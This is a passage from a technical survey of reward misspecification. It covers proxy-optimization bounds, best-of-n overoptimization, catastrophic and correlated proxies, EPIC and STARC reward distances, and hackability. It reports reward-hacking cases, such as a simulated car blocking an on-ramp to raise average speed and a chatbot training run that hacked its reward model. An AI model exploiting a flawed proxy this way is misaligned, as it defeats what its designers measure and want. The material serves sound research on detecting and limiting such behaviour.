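Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argue that maxima are flat whenever a person chooses from a continuum of responses or cutoffs and no option is dominated, meaning each is the best choice under some beliefs. They conclude that getting probabilities and payoffs exactly right matters little. Related evidence comes from prediction, where Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear formulas with random weights outperformed human judges. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats the effect as useful because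 it lets designers choose the system that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

A flat peak reduces the loss from a given mistake, but it also makes a larger mistake more likely. If V were −0.1x² instead of −x², the same error of 0.1x would move the agent's choice to 0.5 rather than 0.05, and the loss would be 0.025, ten times as large. This is why the loss formula uses the inverse of the curvature.

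A small percentage loss can still be a large sum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards note that 1% of a billion-dollar decision is ten million dollars.

### Stable decision problems

Someone who has only an approximate utility function usually has only approximate probabilities too. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) ask whether the loss goes to zero as both approximations approach the truth. They call a problem strongly stable if the loss goes to zero for every sequence of approximations and every nearly optimal decision based on them. They call it weakly stable if this holds only for some choice of nearly optimal decisions.

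Kadane and Chuang proved that errors in the utility function don't affect whether a decision problem is stable, if the largest error goes to zero. This fits the 2ε bound, under which the loss from such errors also goes to zero. Stability therefore depends on the probabilities and on the shape of the true utility. A problem is strongly stable if utility is bounded and varies continuously with the unknown facts, equally smoothly for all decisions.

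Estimating an unknown number with a penalty equal to the squared error is unstable if the number can be anything. Suppose a person believes that the number averages 0 and therefore guesses 0. The true distribution matches this belief except that, with a probability of one in a million, the number is a million. The true average is then about 1, and the expected penalty for guessing 0 is about 1 higher than for the best guess. Replacing both millions with billions brings the belief even closer to the truth, but the difference in penalty remains about 1. The problem becomes stable if the number is confined to a bounded range or if the penalty is the absolute error instead of its square.

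These results show that the loss eventually vanishes, but unlike the gap and curvature arguments, they give no rate. A stable problem can still have a large loss at any particular level of error.

### Where the small losses end

The curvature formula fails when the best option is at the edge of the feasible set, because the slope of V need not be zero there. Let V = 0.05x on the interval from −1 to 1, so that the best choice is x = 1, and let the error be −εx. While ε is below 0.05, the proxy still increases with x and the agent loses nothing. When ε is just above 0.05, the proxy decreases with x, so the agent switches to x = −1 and loses 0.1, almost the full 2ε. Linear utilities over regions with flat sides behave like this in general, because their best option is at a corner and a small change in the error can move the choice to a distant corner.

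Near-ties between very different options also rule out the quadratic rate. Suppose V has two peaks far apart, with heights of 1 and 0.99. An error of slightly more than 0.005 that lowers the first peak and raises the second makes the agent choose the second. The agent then loses 0.01, again nearly 2ε. The theorems on action gaps average over many decisions, few of which are near-ties, but this averaging doesn't help an agent that makes one large decision.

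The error can also create a peak where V has none. In the V = −x² example, the error could be zero everywhere except in a narrow bump around x = 0.8, where the true utility is −0.64. If the bump is 0.6 high, the proxy score there is −0.04, so the agent still chooses x = 0 and loses nothing. If the bump is 0.7 high, the score is +0.06, so the agent chooses a point near 0.8 and loses about 0.64. In both cases the error and its slope are zero around the true optimum, so the curvature formula gives a loss of zero. The exact bound L²/(2m) accounts for the bump, because L must be at least as large as the slope of its steep sides. But finding L requires knowing the slope of the error everywhere the agent could go, and tests near x = 0 would find no error.

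## When the error is small only on average

A narrow bump barely changes a proxy's average error, because few outcomes fall inside it. But designers can usually measure only the average error. Training fits a reward model to a sample of outputs, and testing compares the model with human judgements on another sample. Both measure the average error under the distribution that produced the samples. Optimization then changes that distribution, so the average error changes too.

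### From one distribution to another

Let π₀ be the base policy and π the optimized one. The average size of the error after optimization is

E_π|X| = Σ π₀(o) · [π(o)/π₀(o)] · |X(o)|,

summed over outcomes o. The ratio in brackets is the coverage of each outcome. If it never exceeds C, then

E_π|X| ≤ C · E_π₀|X|.

For example, if optimization makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as before, the average error grows at most a hundredfold.

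This bound depends on the largest ratio, even if the optimized policy rarely produces that outcome. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the two sums of squares, gives a version that averages over the ratios:

E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] ≤ √( χ²(π ‖ π₀) · Var(X) ).

Here Var(X) is the variance of the error under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average coverage under the optimized policy, minus 1. The true gain over the base policy is the proxy gain minus the left-hand side, so it is at least the proxy gain minus the square root. A constant error has zero variance, so it again does no harm.

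For the doctor who starts from a random pick, the errors have a variance of 0.0725. Always prescribing B makes B four times as likely as before, so χ² is 3, and the square root of the variance times χ² is 0.47 years. Subtracting this from the forecast gain of 1.98 years leaves a guaranteed gain of about 1.5 years. The bound based on the uniform error guaranteed only 1.2 years, and the actual gain was 1.6.

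The bound works well here because coverage can't exceed 4 with four treatments. A language model can produce far more outcomes, and optimization can make some of them millions of times as likely. If the optimized policy produces an outcome that the base policy never produces, the coverage is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The starting distribution must be the one on which the error was measured. For a reward model, this is usually its training data, and both the prompts and the responses in that data may differ from those in later use. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) therefore treats coverage relative to the training data as a factor that amplifies the reward model's error.

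### One bad outcome in 10,000

Suppose a base policy produces a terrible outcome, with true utility V = 0, once in 10,000 draws. The true utility of all other outcomes is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy scores those outcomes perfectly, but it gives the terrible outcome a score of 1, higher than any other.

The average error is 0.0001, and the correlation between proxy and true utility is 0.9994. A test on 1,000 outputs would miss the terrible outcome about nine times in ten. Best-of-n picks that outcome whenever it appears among the n draws, and this happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

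| n | Chance of the terrible outcome | KL (nats) | Average V | True gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.91 | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 0.98 | +0.48 | +0.42 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.9 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 | 0.37 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.2 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The last column is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. True utility peaks at about n = 100 and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. At n = 10,000, the agent would do better with a single random draw. For that n, the usual formula bounds the divergence at 8.21 nats, and a sharper bound by Beirami and colleagues gives 8.18.

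The simpler coverage bound also applies to best-of-n. An outcome can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so its coverage is at most n. At n = 10,000, the average error is therefore at most 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, and the actual value is 0.63.

### The smallest loss anyone can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method can do when it knows only the proxy's average squared error under the base policy. Let ε be the square root of that average, and let C be the average coverage of some good policy that the method tries to match. For C of at least 16, they proved that no method can guarantee a loss below

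¼ · √C · ε

relative to the good policy. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, this is a quarter of the range of V if V runs from 0 to 1. When the base policy seldom does what a good policy would do, a small measured error reveals little about how the proxy scores good behaviour.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bounded the loss by the sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with V between 0 and 1, they are

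C/n + √n · ε.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good output, and the second term grows because they are also more likely to include one that the proxy badly overrates. With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can't do better in general. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound only by a factor of 100. Best-of-n achieves a rate proportional to ε, up to a logarithm, if the good policy's coverage is limited for every outcome and not only on average. A more cautious selection rule that they designed achieves this rate without that condition.

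In another experiment, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, generated 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and the answer that scored highest under a reward model was kept. Accuracy was 5.6% below that of the base policy with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, and 13.1% above it with one of 7 billion.

Squared error is an awkward measure for best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that it depends on the proxy's scale, which doesn't affect which response best-of-n picks. The paper instead measures error by pairwise win rates, which gives better guarantees for best-of-n, but a large n can still lead to reward hacking.

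### Worlds with a catastrophic proxy

In the example with 10,000 draws, the designer was unlucky to have a proxy that ranked the worst outcome first. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* when a test of average agreement can rule out such a proxy. In their model, researchers test an agent's value function U against the human one, V, and deploy the agent if it passes.

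They define an optimizer as a rule that turns a starting distribution, a target function and a level of optimizing power k into a new distribution over states of the world. It must meet four conditions:

- At k = 0 the distribution stays the same.
- The expected target value never falls as k rises.
- As k goes to infinity, all the probability moves to states whose target value is near the maximum.
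- The expected target value approaches that maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent when the target is bounded. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which gives the same distribution as maximization with a KL penalty of β = 1/k.

A proxy is catastrophic if optimizing it drives expected true utility to its lowest possible value as k goes to infinity. This must happen for every optimizer and every starting distribution. Cross and colleagues also define a partial version, in which true utility ends no higher than some level η.

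Cross and colleagues' first framework has a finite number N of states, with values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if it differs from V in at most a fraction β of the states. They proved that if V is not constant and no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N. They construct one by copying V and changing the value of the worst state to 1. If β is below 1/N, only V passes.

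Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches:

| Switches | Human value V | Agent's value U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but still causes a crash. An error rate of 25% is high, but each added switch doubles the number of states, so one error is a smaller fraction of them. With 30 switches, a single error among about a billion states is enough to cause a crash.

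The result is milder if people regard some states as perfect. Suppose m states have a true value of 1 and V takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when β is at least (m + 1)/N. If the proxy also gave one of the perfect states a value of 1, some optimizer could choose that state without causing harm. A catastrophic proxy must therefore undervalue every perfect state and overvalue a worst one.

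The second framework replaces the list of states with a continuous world, the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, where n is the number of ways the world can vary. V and U are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The researchers can sample states from any probability density. A proxy passes if its error exceeds a tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy passes for every V and every α and β between 0 and 1, however small.

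The proof adds a thin spike to V in three steps:

1. Clamp V to a slightly narrower range, such as 0.005 to 0.995 when α = 0.01. This changes no value by more than α and leaves no state with a value of 1.
2. At a state b where V is 0, add a cone that rises to 1. Add a second cone at another state that falls to 0, so that the proxy still takes every value in the range.
3. Make both cones so narrow that the sampled states fall inside them with probability less than β.

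The peak at b is now the proxy's only maximum. As k grows, any optimizer moves all the probability towards b, and the expected true utility goes to 0 because V is continuous.

In a world with many dimensions, a spike in the error doesn't have to be steep. A ball of radius 0.1 fills a fifth of a one-dimensional world but only about one part in four billion of a ten-dimensional one. So knowing the error changes slowly helps a tester a lot in one dimension but hardly at all in ten.

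Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call their spiked proxy unnatural and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They suggest one that favours simple functions, but the result would depend on how one defines simplicity. Their third framework doesn't rely on spikes. Its proxy includes everything people care about but gives it the wrong weights.

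The theorems also assume unlimited optimizing power. Suppose instead that the agent starts from the distribution the researchers sampled and makes no state more than C times as likely. It then reaches states with errors above α with probability at most Cβ, so its average error is at most α + Cβ. With α = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and C = 1,000, the bound is 0.011. The spike becomes catastrophic only because moving all the probability towards one point makes C grow without limit.

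### Correlated proxies

Designers often choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, over the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

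One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars behave like human drivers. But an optimized car stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it so that highway traffic can keep moving fast. Average speed rises while the blocked drivers wait indefinitely. This proxy can't have a useful uniform error bound, but the definition allows large errors in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

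Let G_V and G_U be the optimized policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward. Each gain is an average per step, with later steps discounted, and is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

G_V ≥ (1/r) · [ G_U − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ],

where χ² compares the occupancy measures of the two policies, rescaled to add up to 1. In these units, the proxy reward is r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much that remainder can grow, as it did for the error above. The scale of the proxy doesn't matter, which avoids the problem with squared error. A small squared error still implies a high correlation. If it is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9.

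A lower r increases the factor 1/r, but it also increases the amount subtracted, and the net effect is a weaker guarantee. For a given χ², the guaranteed gain is at most 0.63√χ² when r is 0.9 and 0.27√χ² when r is 0.5. Even a high correlation doesn't always guarantee a gain. In the example with one terrible outcome, r is 0.9994, but at n = 10,000 the bound subtracts 2.4 standard deviations from a proxy gain of 1.7.

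Anyone with an estimate of r can calculate the bound without knowing the optimized policy's true reward. If the bound is positive, the policy is better than the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found cases where the bound isn't positive for any policy, even though some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards. In those cases, maximizing the bound avoids reward hacking but may leave the agent with the base policy.

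The inequality uses chi-squared divergence because it grows in proportion to coverage, while KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of coverage. Suppose optimization raises an outcome's probability to 1%. If the outcome started at one in 10,000, it adds about 0.05 nats to the KL divergence and 1 to the chi-squared divergence. If it started at one in a million, it adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages very unusual behaviour much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

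The comparison must also cover which states a policy reaches, not only how it acts in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range over time. Its occupancy measure was very different from the base policy's even though its choices in each state looked similar. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty on differences in action probabilities alone can't guarantee an improvement in general. Comparing action probabilities is the same as comparing occupancy measures for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but the two can differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

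Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio from the output of a second network, which they trained to distinguish the optimized policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They tested the method in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

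| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

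Without a penalty, the optimized policy did worse than the base policy in all five environments. Optimizing with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy improved on the base policy in every environment, though in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. For the chatbot, the medians under the two penalties were close, but one of the five runs with the KL penalty ended in reward hacking. Another model rated that run's responses above the base policy's only 12% of the time, compared with about 52% or more for every run with the chi-squared penalty.

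Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so these results show each penalty at its best. A designer who can't observe true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The theory suggests a value, but that value depends on r, which is also unknown without some measurements of true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against the worst true reward compatible with the assumed correlation. Its policies had better worst-case performance and more stable results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

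## Distances between reward functions and the guarantees they carry

Most of the bounds so far start from the error X = U − V, which can be large merely because the proxy is on a different scale. The error can also be tiny even when the proxy ranks policies in exactly the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0.001 for one action and −0.001 for another, and the proxy has the signs reversed. The error is only 0.002 in magnitude for each action, but an agent that optimizes the proxy chooses the policy with the lowest true value.

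### Potential shaping

In sequential problems, a designer can also change the reward at every step without changing the ranking of policies. In potential shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum of rewards over a whole path, each later state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted at the next step. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because s₀ is the starting state.

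For example, an agent starts in state A, moves to B or C, and stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.5, and the potentials are 2 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C.

| Move | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| A to C | 0.4 | +3 | 3.4 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in C | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Under the true reward, going to B is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and going to C is worth 0.4. Under the shaped reward, B is worth −2 + 1 = −1, and C is worth 3.4 − 2.5 − 1.25 − … = −1.6. Both values fall by 2, the potential of A, so B is still better by 0.6. The penalties for staying in C more than cancel the bonus for entering it. The largest error is 5, so the bound for a uniform error allows a loss of 20, but the actual loss is zero.

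Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities, and that any other addition to the reward changes the optimal policies for some reward function in some environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) builds on this theorem.

### EPIC

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues point out that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward, and that a good result applies only to the environment tested. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

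Their alternative is a distance between the two reward functions themselves, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward function R with a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

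The second step removes scale. Testers choose a distribution over moves and calculate the correlation ρ between the canonical forms of V and U on moves drawn from it. The EPIC distance is

D = √( (1 − ρ)/2 ),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent that optimizes U exactly has a regret of at most

16 · K · ‖V‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

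where ‖V‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K limits how much more often the optimal policies for V and U make any move, at any time step, than the test distribution does. It plays the same role as coverage in the bounds for average error.

The constants make this a weak guarantee. Suppose γ = 0.99, ‖V‖₂ = 1 and the most value that can be lost is 100. Even with K = 1, its lowest possible value, the bound is 1,600 times the distance, so it is below 100 only if the correlation is above 0.992. With K = 1,000, the correlation must be within about eight billionths of 1. For a uniform test distribution, Gleave and colleagues guarantee only that K is no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions.

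They also tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives each proxy's distance from the true reward, measured on moves made by a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. The last column gives the true return of agents trained on each proxy. Agents trained on the true reward got a true return of −5.19.

| Proxy | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
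|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good return. Gleave and colleagues built a fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely went there and the expert almost never did, so the distances computed from either policy's data were smaller for Mirage than for any learned reward. Data from the mixture of the two policies revealed the difference, because the mixture often got past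 the wall and then wandered.

### STARC

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also depend on how the environment works. Computing each distance takes three steps.

1. Canonicalize. Replace each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward.
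2. Normalize. Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Compare. Measure the distance between the two normalized functions.

One way to canonicalize a reward function R starts with any fixed policy. Let W(s) be the expected discounted reward under R from following that policy from state s. The canonical reward for taking action a in state s is then the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′) − W(s) over the next state s′. This is how much more discounted reward the agent expects from taking a once and then following the policy than from following the policy from the start.

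In the three-state example, let the fixed policy choose B or C with equal probability. Under the true reward, W is 0.7 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The canonical reward is 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.7 = 0.3 for moving to B, −0.3 for moving to C, and 0 for staying in B or C. The shaped reward has the same four canonical values, so its distance from the true reward is zero. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

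The doctor's forecast gives a distance above zero. With only one decision to make, canonicalizing amounts to subtracting the average over the four treatments.

| Treatment | V minus its average | U minus its average | V normalized | U normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.125 | 1.775 | 0.451 | 0.368 |
| B | 1.625 | 1.975 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.027 | 0.057 |
| D | −3.875 | −4.025 | −0.823 | −0.833 |

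The normalizing step divides by the square root of the sum of squares, which is 4.71 for V and 4.83 for U. The distance between the last two columns, the square root of the sum of squared differences, is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives 0.055 here. The EPIC formula also gives 0.055, from the correlation of 0.994 between V and U.

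This distance limits the doctor's loss. If U ranks one treatment above another that is truly better, the true normalized gap between them is at most the difference between their errors in the normalized columns. Since the squares of all the errors add up to 0.11², that difference is at most √2 × 0.11 = 0.156. Multiplying by 4.71 converts this to a loss of at most 0.73 years, compared with the actual loss of 0.5 years.

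Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a bound of this kind always holds. That is, there must be a constant a such that whenever the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J_V(π₁) − J_V(π₂) ≤ a · (max J_V − min J_V) · d(V, U).

J_V is a policy's value under the true reward, so the bracket is the range from the worst policy to the best. A distance is complete if there is also a constant b such that, for every V and U, some such pair of policies loses at least b times the range times the distance. If a distance is sound, it can't be small for a dangerous proxy. Completeness also rules out large distances for harmless proxies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties equals a STARC distance up to constant factors.

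Completeness concerns pairs of policies, and both policies in the pair with the large loss may be mediocre. An agent that picks the best policy under U can still lose nothing, as the doctor would if treatment A were much better than the rest.

The constants depend on the environment and can be very large. Suppose half of a million treatments are worth 8 years and half are worth 2. A forecast is right about all but one bad treatment, which it scores slightly above 8. A doctor who follows it loses the full range of 6 years, although the distance is only about 0.002, so the constant a must be at least 500. A different STARC distance divides by the range and takes the largest difference instead of the root of the summed squares. Its constant is 2 for single decisions, but calculating this distance requires testers to find the largest error, which is as hard as establishing a uniform bound.

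Skalse and colleagues also proved that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Its regret bound is proportional to the size of the rewards, ‖V‖₂. In an environment where actions make little difference, the rewards can be large while the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny. An agent can then lose that whole gap even when the EPIC distance is small. EPIC is incomplete because some pairs of rewards have a positive distance even though they rank policies alike in every environment. DARD, a 2022 variant of EPIC by Wulfe and colleagues, uses information about the environment but can still give a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible moves.

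EPIC has an advantage when the environment may change, because its formula doesn't involve transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can be complete for all environments at once. In an environment where actions affect neither the next state nor the reward, every proxy is harmless.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair they calculated the regret of optimizing one reward instead of the other. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance used in the doctor's example. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, which still leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. *Reward Distance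 Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which studies comparisons based on few sampled moves, describes STARC's advantage over the older distances as marginal.

In larger environments, the distance must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy (the actual distance is 0) and 1.71 between the true reward and one with the opposite sign (the actual distance is 2). The estimates ranked four test rewards in the expected order, so they could help a designer choose among proxies. They are not accurate enough for a regret bound, which depends on the actual size of the distance.

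*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances mainly for datasets that contain the true rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses one as a training objective, training a reward model for robots by minimizing its EPIC distance from a target.

For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) rescales each reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then compares the score distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This comparison can miss disagreements between reward models, since two models can produce the same distribution of scores and still rank the outputs in opposite orders.

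### Rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues use a geometric picture that helps explain what STARC distances measure. Each policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it can be treated as a point in space. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. For the doctor's four treatments, the polytope is a tetrahedron in which each corner represents always prescribing one treatment and the points inside represent choosing at random.

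A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value rises as its point moves in that direction. Potential shaping changes a reward only at right angles to the polytope, so it doesn't affect how policies' values compare. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both rewards onto the polytope and measure the angle between the projections. This angle is a STARC distance, and it is 0° if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 180° if they rank them in opposite orders. For the doctor's forecast, it is 6.3°.

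An exact maximizer chooses the corner farthest in the proxy's direction. As the proxy turns away from the true reward, the maximizer at first keeps choosing the same corner and loses no true value. Past a critical angle, it switches to another corner.

### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) sought a stronger guarantee than a small loss. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy's value can never lower the true value.

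One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is deterministic. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 but a true value of 1.

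Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any stochastic policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same is true if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a proof based on slopes, which has a simple geometric form for rewards. If there is any angle between the two projected rewards, some direction raises one value and lowers the other, so a small step in that direction from any policy inside the polytope produces a reversal.

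For a finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one, provided the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem.

The impossibility result is consistent with the bounds on regret, because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss. Suppose the doctor's forecast errors were a hundred times smaller, so that the forecast is 7.997 years for A, 7.504 for B and 1.999 for D. The doctor now prescribes A and loses nothing. But a lottery that gives A with probability 0.917 and D otherwise has a true average of 7.502 years and a forecast average of 7.499. The forecast ranks B above the lottery, although B is actually worse by 0.002 years, which is less than a day. This reversal makes the forecast hackable,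 but with errors of at most 0.004 years, no reversal can lose more than 0.008 years.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals below some size. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider it too restrictive as a test of whether a proxy is reasonable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a tolerance for errors in transition probabilities, counting a reversal only if the gap between the two policies' values exceeds ε under both rankings. The same tolerance works for errors in rewards. If the proxy's value for every policy is within ε of the true value, the two gaps in a reversal add up to at most 2ε, so they can't both exceed ε.

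Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable, but to show that they can't be safely optimized, it would also have to show that some reversal in how the proxy and the true reward rank policies loses much true value, and that optimization leads to that reversal. They acknowledge elsewhere that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so a proxy that would undervalue that policy does no harm.

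### Where the turning point comes from

The polytope also explains why true reward can rise at first and fall later. Suppose an agent starts at a policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true value rises too if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°. With an angle of 30° and both rewards scaled to length 1, each unit of distance adds cos 30°, about 0.87, to the true value.

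Eventually the agent reaches a face of the polytope and has to slide along it, which can raise or lower the true value depending on the face's tilt. In two dimensions, suppose the true reward is 30° from the proxy's direction, and the line pointing straight out through the face is 40° from the proxy's direction on the same side. Sliding along the face then adds sin(40° − 30°), or 0.17, to the true value per unit of distance. If the outward line is only 20° from the proxy's direction, the true value falls by 0.17 per unit while the proxy score keeps rising. The true value falls when the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the outward line.

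The agent may hit many faces before it reaches the proxy's maximum. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases as it goes, so later faces are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction. A fall in true value therefore becomes more likely as optimization continues. It is less likely when the angle between the rewards is small. They use this angle to derive a rule for stopping early.

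Experiments tested the prediction in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random MDPs, with 30,400 combinations of environment and proxy. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That share depends on the choice of proxies, which were made by blending the true reward with a second random reward in ten proportions. The result shows that this pattern can occur without anyone designing a proxy to cause it, but it doesn't estimate how often it occurs with the proxies that designers use.

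## Selecting harder on a noisy proxy: light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

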